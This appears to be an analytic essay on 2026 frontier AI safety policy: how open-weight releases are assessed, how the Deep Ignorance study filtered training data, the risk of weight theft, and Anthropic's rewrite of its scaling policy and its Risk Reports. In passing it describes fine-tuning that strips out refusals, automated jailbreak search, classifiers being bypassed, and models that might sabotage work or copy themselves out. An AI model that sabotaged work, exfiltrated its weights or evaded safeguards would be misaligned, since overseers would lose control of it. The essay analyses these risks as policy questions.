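The margin was thin in biology. The fine-tuned model matched o3 in the outside tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. A month before the release, OpenAI had begun to treat another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with more data or better tools might get further. But they didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

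*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes Thinking Machines Lab's similar assessment of Inkling, which included internal tests, testing by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's most harmful abilities. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Inkling wasn't at the frontier even among those models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, it scored 54.3%, against 62.1% for the best open model in the company's comparison and 80.0% for Claude Fable 5. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use.

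The Inkling model card gives no figures for the weapons and hacking tests in which the company suppressed the model's refusals. The safety scores it gives mostly measure how the model responds with its refusals intact, and an attacker would remove those refusals first.

Some researchers want worst-case tests to become a condition of release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls them a necessary step, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model can do. It also lists other changes people can make to a published model, including merging it with a second model or deleting parts of it. No developer can test every combination, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

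### Safeguards meant to survive release

A developer could try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering a model's training data. Most earlier attempts to make safeguards permanent modified a model after training, and attackers could undo the changes within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

The researchers listed terms related to biological threats and removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining data. A milder version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the last phase of training. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), and tested them on biology questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

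The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but they did no better than chance on the threat questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

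That attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so an attacker with a modest budget could go much further. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, but think good training data would be harder to get than the chips. The harmless dataset and tests they used cost their creators more than $200,000, and a dangerous dataset would probably need scarcer expertise.

The filtered models also answered well when the relevant passage was in the prompt, as it would be if an attacker gave the model a search tool. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful subjects, helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. The researchers defend filtering by pointing out that a person who can find the passage may not gain much from the model.

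It isn't clear whether the result carries over to larger models. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model was as good at biology as its general ability would predict. OpenAI's filtering may have been too light, or a more capable model may be better at filling in the missing knowledge.

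If filtering does work at scale, closed developers should want it too, because it is one of the few safeguards that would remain if the weights were stolen. A company could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Filtering might suit pathogens, where the dangerous facts come from a small share of documents. Hacking and AI research would be much harder to filter out, since both draw on the programming skill that customers pay for.

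### How long protection lasts if open models catch up

Developers can also argue that protecting weights helps only for a very short time, because a thief gains almost nothing from a closed model once an equally capable open one appears. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Astral Codex Ten's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (summer 2026) puts the lag at about six months and says it has held for several years.

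In the earlier invented example, the theft and possible publication of a model that helps with weapons added about 2.1 units of risk over a year. If an equally capable open model appeared after six months, the added risk would fall to about 1, and if it appeared after four, to 0.7. This also weakens the argument that theft is worse because it is irreversible.

But the lag reduces the value of filters just as much. In the same example, use of the product contributed 10 units over a year, and with a four-month lag it would contribute about 3.3. A company that mentions the lag only when discussing security is being selective.

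The period of protection is also easy to underestimate. In the earlier example, a model goes on sale six months after training, so if an open equivalent appears four months after launch, the weights need guarding for ten months. By then the company will probably have a newer model that is ahead of every open one, protected by the same buildings and access controls. Open models also lag partly because companies guard their weights. If thieves regularly published the best models, the lag would shrink to the time a theft takes, so the present lag is poor evidence that security doesn't matter.

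A delay of a few months helps most when defenders can use it. Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser in April 2026. Defenders with early access can fix such flaws before an open model finds them. Thinking Machines Lab therefore suggests releasing models in stages, starting with monitored access and vetted defenders, and publishing the weights only when the evidence supports it.

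The same few months help less against pathogens, because new vaccines usually take longer to develop. In AI research, a thief's gain may last longer than the delay. At the 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Anthropic estimated, four months bring about a 3.3-fold increase, and a thief who gets that increase early can also start on the next model early.

The argument from rival models becomes more dangerous when every developer uses it. If each company may match the weakest protection around a comparable model, the least careful developer sets the level for all of them. A single open release of a comparable model then lowers that level to no protection at all. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would be little help by itself, since any security at all would meet it. Google's point that its levels depend on the whole field adopting them is a good reason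 for common rules, but without such rules any company can use it as an excuse for weaker protection.

Small increases in capability can also add up. Suppose each open release is 3% more capable than the best one before it, a difference too small for noisy tests to detect reliably. After 24 releases the best open model would be about twice as capable, though no single developer had made a significant difference. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds. OpenAI's first question about gpt-oss addressed absolute risk, because the answer didn't depend on what others had published. Thinking Machines Lab based its conclusion about Inkling on a comparison with the open models of July 2026, and the next developer can include Inkling in the same comparison.

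## From two standards to one argument: Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

For a closed model, the security and deployment standards remain separate tasks. Anthropic first applied both at ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. The company had not established that the model had crossed CBRN-3, its lower weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, which was sufficient reason under its policy.

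For deployment, the main addition was the classifiers that screen requests and replies for weapons subjects. Anthropic also counts bug bounties, red-teaming, exemptions for trusted users and threat intelligence (studying how real attackers use its products) among its ASL-3 protections. For security, Anthropic had planned to give researchers tools that don't expose the weights, scan outside software before installation, and buy staff computers directly from vetted manufacturers. Many of these planned security controls already existed in 2024, when Anthropic was still developing the classifiers, so the deployment standard probably changed the company's practices more than the security standard did.

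### Anthropic's verdict on the paired standards

When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, it published an assessment of the previous two and a half years. It concluded that the ASL-3 standards had been feasible at a reasonable cost. Anthropic had built more accurate classifiers to meet the deployment standard, and some other companies had since adopted similar ones to guard against biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and California, New York and the EU had begun to require them.

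Anthropic gave no example of a security control that it adopted because of the standard, perhaps to avoid revealing its defences to attackers. Whatever the reason, most of its evidence of success concerns deployment.

Anthropic was less happy with the thresholds. It had hoped that crossing one would be a clear event it could cite when urging governments and rivals to act. Instead its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company applied its safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade others.

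Merging the two standards does not address this problem, because a developer still has to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic's reasons for abandoning fixed standards concern the higher levels, which it had named but never written.

### One claim about two routes

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic still uses ASLs as names for the protections on its existing models. For more capable models, it found that listing specific controls in advance was "overly rigid", so it now prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover. For chemical and biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that these attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

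That claim covers both routes, but on a strict reading it doesn't let a developer offset weak protection on one with strong protection on the other. If theft alone made the attackers significantly more dangerous, the claim would be false no matter how good the filters were. Anthropic has, however, removed the separate criteria for each route.

The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table follows version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

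| Threshold | What any frontier developer should argue | What Anthropic plans regardless of its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for novices with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more dangerous through the product or stolen weights | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed for new weapons | Well-funded teams won't become significantly more dangerous by either route | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and advise policymakers on early detection |
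| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | The models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities, their behaviour and its own monitoring |
| Automated research, above all in AI | Neither users backed by leading states, nor thieves, nor top-level insiders, nor the models themselves will become a catastrophic danger | Security research, central logs, alignment assessments, better red-teaming, and reports that outsiders review |

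The last two columns differ most in the bottom row, where Anthropic thinks the industry needs security roughly at RAND's SL4 but won't promise to reach that level alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Anthropic also argues that one company may be unable to meet the highest security levels, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". This argument is weaker than it looks because Anthropic itself recommends SL4 for the most dangerous models, and RAND did not call SL4 impossible. The old policy left open whether such models would need more than ASL-4 security, so Anthropic might later have required SL5. But it had not written that requirement, and it could have written one for SL4. Anthropic did consider defining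 the higher standards so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this because it would have defeated their purpose.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made clear that the company may pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's board, request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

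Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new weapons. In Anthropic's February wording, a model reached it if it could significantly help teams with expert support make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the revised wording, the model must be able to substitute for scarce specialists, but the weapons need only be as destructive as the pandemic. Because the new threshold requires more help with less destructive weapons, it is unclear whether models will reach it earlier or later than the old one.

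Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees the pace of AI progress double or expects it to, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the change and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. It isn't met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown with other causes. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

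The fixed standards also changed, so revision alone doesn't count against the new design. But a change in wording has a larger effect under the new design, because it has no list of controls that stays the same when the threshold moves.

### Where the separation survives

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, keeps the central aims of both ASL-3 standards. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but only hopes and expects that they will remain sufficient, since attackers adapt. Its duty to make sure the measures work is therefore weaker than under the 2025 policy, which required it to show that they met the standard.

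Security and safeguards are also separate areas of the Roadmap, along with alignment and policy. Security covers theft, sabotage and manipulation of the models, and safeguards cover dangerous use, both through Anthropic's products and inside the company. Anthropic calls the Roadmap's contents public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

Every three to six months, the company must also publish a Risk Report that explains how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. Each report must describe the company's security measures, deployment safeguards and alignment measures, and discuss how effective they are. The chapters are organized by threat, however. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the chapter on misaligned models has a heading for weight security among the measures that block a model's actions, alongside sandboxes (isolated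 environments for running a model's code). This helps readers who want to know how Anthropic would stop a model that tried to copy itself, but it is less convenient for those who want a single assessment of weight theft.

### The security goals so far

The Roadmap had four goals relevant to weight security in 2026. The dates come from the current version and from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of earlier goals.

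| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | In progress, with the physical security of data centres newly added |
| Try out the company's main workflows under extreme security, and estimate the cost | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", mostly without the physical controls |
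| Build a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, and running on production systems |
| Keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them | 1 January 2027 | In progress |

Anthropic called the two middle goals "moonshots". In May it postponed the trial of extreme security so that staff could work on the ordinary improvements, which it thought would do more for safety in the short term. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built test environments, measured some of the lost productivity, and planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. Anthropic seems to have changed its mind about isolation because of the trial, which is a good reason to run such trials before a model needs the protection.

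The check on answers could help Anthropic notice if an attacker secretly replaced a model with an altered one, because the answers would no longer match the approved weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic added cryptographic signatures to all its internal traffic between models and users, and these have already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

Anthropic could measure one of its safeguards goals much more precisely than its security goals. It had aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programmes combined. It tested an automated system on eight questions about biological weapons against three generations of classifiers, 24 combinations in all. The system matched the best human attempt in one combination and beat it in the other 23, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. Anthropic judged the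 result itself, and eight questions are a small sample, but outside bounty hunters had set the benchmark. The security goals have no such outside benchmark, and Anthropic withholds parts of the public Roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

The result also raises a concern about deployment safeguards, because if Anthropic can automate the search for jailbreaks, a well-funded attacker may be able to as well.

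### The first threshold under the new design

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. According to a document published the day before, the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold.

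This is the first test of what Anthropic gave up. Under the 2025 table, a similar acceleration would have required at least ASL-4 security, so Anthropic would have had to write and meet that standard or restrict further training. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold activates the plans in the bottom row of the table above, some of which are unfinished. The central logs were due seven weeks after the declaration and the broad security improvements almost eight months after it. Anthropic had expected to reach the threshold in early 2027 at the soonest and had hoped to achieve most of its goals by then.

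Anthropic may have declared the threshold early to get a warning before the models arrived. In that case, some delay in the safeguards would be less serious. But Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or when it expects them, according to Zinner, so outsiders can't tell how much time it has.

Three weeks later, in an essay on 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the protection of the weights, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.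 Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

If both reports are accurate, Anthropic has held back training and release separately. The delay to training has much the same effect as the old rule, which made secure weights a condition for training a more capable model, but nothing in version 3.4 appears to have required it. The policy requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures that it can't match. Amodei put the distance between the leading American companies at a few months, so the condition about a clear lead probably didn't apply. If the delay was voluntary, he can also shorten it without breaking the policy.

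The rules may change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported in early November that Anthropic was considering an update to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models. On 12 November, Zinner found nothing newer than the August Risk Report on the company's policy page.

### The dispute over commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier defended Anthropic's security in the dispute over cloud providers, also defended the rewrite. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. He thought people could easily have got the impression that the company had bound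 itself more tightly than it had.

Karnofsky is right about the text, but the 2025 policy's exception for less careful rivals depended on a rival's actions, whereas the new policy makes the highest levels a recommendation from the start. Anthropic wrote in the same document that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

The critics focus on who judges the argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He accepts that nobody can know all the red lines in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company can't name any. He gives the most weight among the new commitments to the Risk Reports, the Roadmap, and the requirement that senior executives, the board and the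 Trust approve big advances in capability.

Anthropic concedes much of this. It warns that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, except that the board and the Trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. The same two people previously judged whether the company had met the ASL-3 standards, but they had to apply published criteria, and an outsider could ask about each one.

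Nathan Calvin, another critic, listed the rewrite among his reasons for doubting the company, because the rewrite dropped commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's reply, which listed costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, including very strict filtering of biology questions, the delay of its Mythos model and support for export controls on chips. These examples and the November delay show that the company will give up revenue without a rule that forces it to, but they don't help predict what it will do when it would have to give up more.

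### Trading one safeguard against the other

A single argument has an advantage when one kind of protection is much cheaper than the other. In the earlier invented example of a model that helps people make weapons, use of the product contributed 10 units of risk and theft about 2.1. If the developer considers a total of 4 acceptable, it can make its filters ten times harder to get past, which brings the total to about 3.1, and leave its security unchanged. Two separate standards might have forced it to spend heavily on security as well, for little benefit.

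Under a strict reading of Anthropic's claim about attackers, a weakness in either security or deployment safeguards might not be excusable. But the company's Risk Reports also include an overall assessment that weighs all the risks together against the benefits, and that assessment could make such a weakness easier to excuse.

The trade is sound only if the estimates behind it are accurate. The example assumed that 5% of stolen models become public. If 20% did, theft would contribute about 8.3, and the total risk would be 9.3 even with the better filters, more than twice what the developer intended to accept. A company with a separate security standard makes a similar guess when it chooses which thieves to keep out, but it does so in public, before it has a finished product waiting for approval.

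An argument organised around attackers can also cover people whom both standards miss, as Anthropic's recommendation for automated research does with insiders. An author who starts from the attacker has to consider everything a dishonest engineer could do. If separate teams worked through deployment and security lists, each might assume that the other had dealt with him.

Google reached a different compromise, keeping its numbered security levels separate from its safety case for deployment. The two companies' deployment methods are now quite similar, since both rely on an argument that the developer itself approves. They differ mainly on security. For a model that can fully automate AI research, both point to RAND's level 4, but Google names it as the level for its own model, while Anthropic only recommends it to the industry. Google may go lower if its rivals are no better protected, but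 outsiders can hold it to account more easily, because if they learned that it was below level 4, they would know it owed an explanation.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks and publish the result, so a company is likely to learn if its filters are weak. Outsiders can't lawfully test how well a company guards its weights, and the company itself may not notice a theft. A published security standard partly makes up for this by letting employees, auditors and regulators know which attackers the company claims to stop, so they can recognise a failure. If the only published claim is that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, an employee who finds a badly protected server can't easily show that the company has broken its word.

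Weak deployment safeguards can also go unnoticed. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, a Spanish-language news article about the August Risk Report, says that from May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, to April 2026, some of the conversations in which outside contractors rated the company's models bypassed its biology classifiers. About 50,000 people took part, in roughly 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic checked the records, it found 1,197 conversations of possible concern. It reviewed the external ones that weren't tests of its own defences and found none that had clearly given someone significant help with a weapon. It still raised its estimate of the risk, because a protection it had believed was active had been off for months.

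Public jailbreaking would not have exposed this gap, because the public product had its filters. Outsiders know about it because Anthropic published it in a Risk Report, which is a point in favour of the new policy. The deployment standard had been in force for almost a year by then, and its separate criteria for monitoring and red-teaming had not revealed the gap sooner.

Independent reviewers can see more than the public. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR reports seeing five passages that the public version of the February Risk Report's section on automated research leaves out, along with an extra document that included an internal review and some of Anthropic's monitoring results. METR also reviewed the August report's section on the subject and, Zinner reports, thought the public version understated how much AI progress had sped up. By METR's calculation,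 the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that defines the threshold, whereas Anthropic had written only that the factor was less than 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

These reviews covered the pace of research, not the protection of the weights. Version 3.4 provides for a broader review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. At least one outside reviewer must then see every section with only legally necessary omissions. The reviewers publish their findings, and the rules bar organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic from reviewing. That would give outsiders a better view of weight security than the 2025 policy did, since the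 ASL-3 auditors only had to report to Anthropic's management.

It isn't clear whether the November declaration triggers this rule. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on future models, but the rule applies to a model that has already crossed it. If no current model has crossed it, the next report could appear without a compulsory review.

Amodei's November proposals for legislation would give the company less discretion. They would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out testing. Regulators could block training as well as release. Such a law would restore a condition from the 2025 policy that the 2026 policy dropped, but someone other than the developer would decide whether it had been met.
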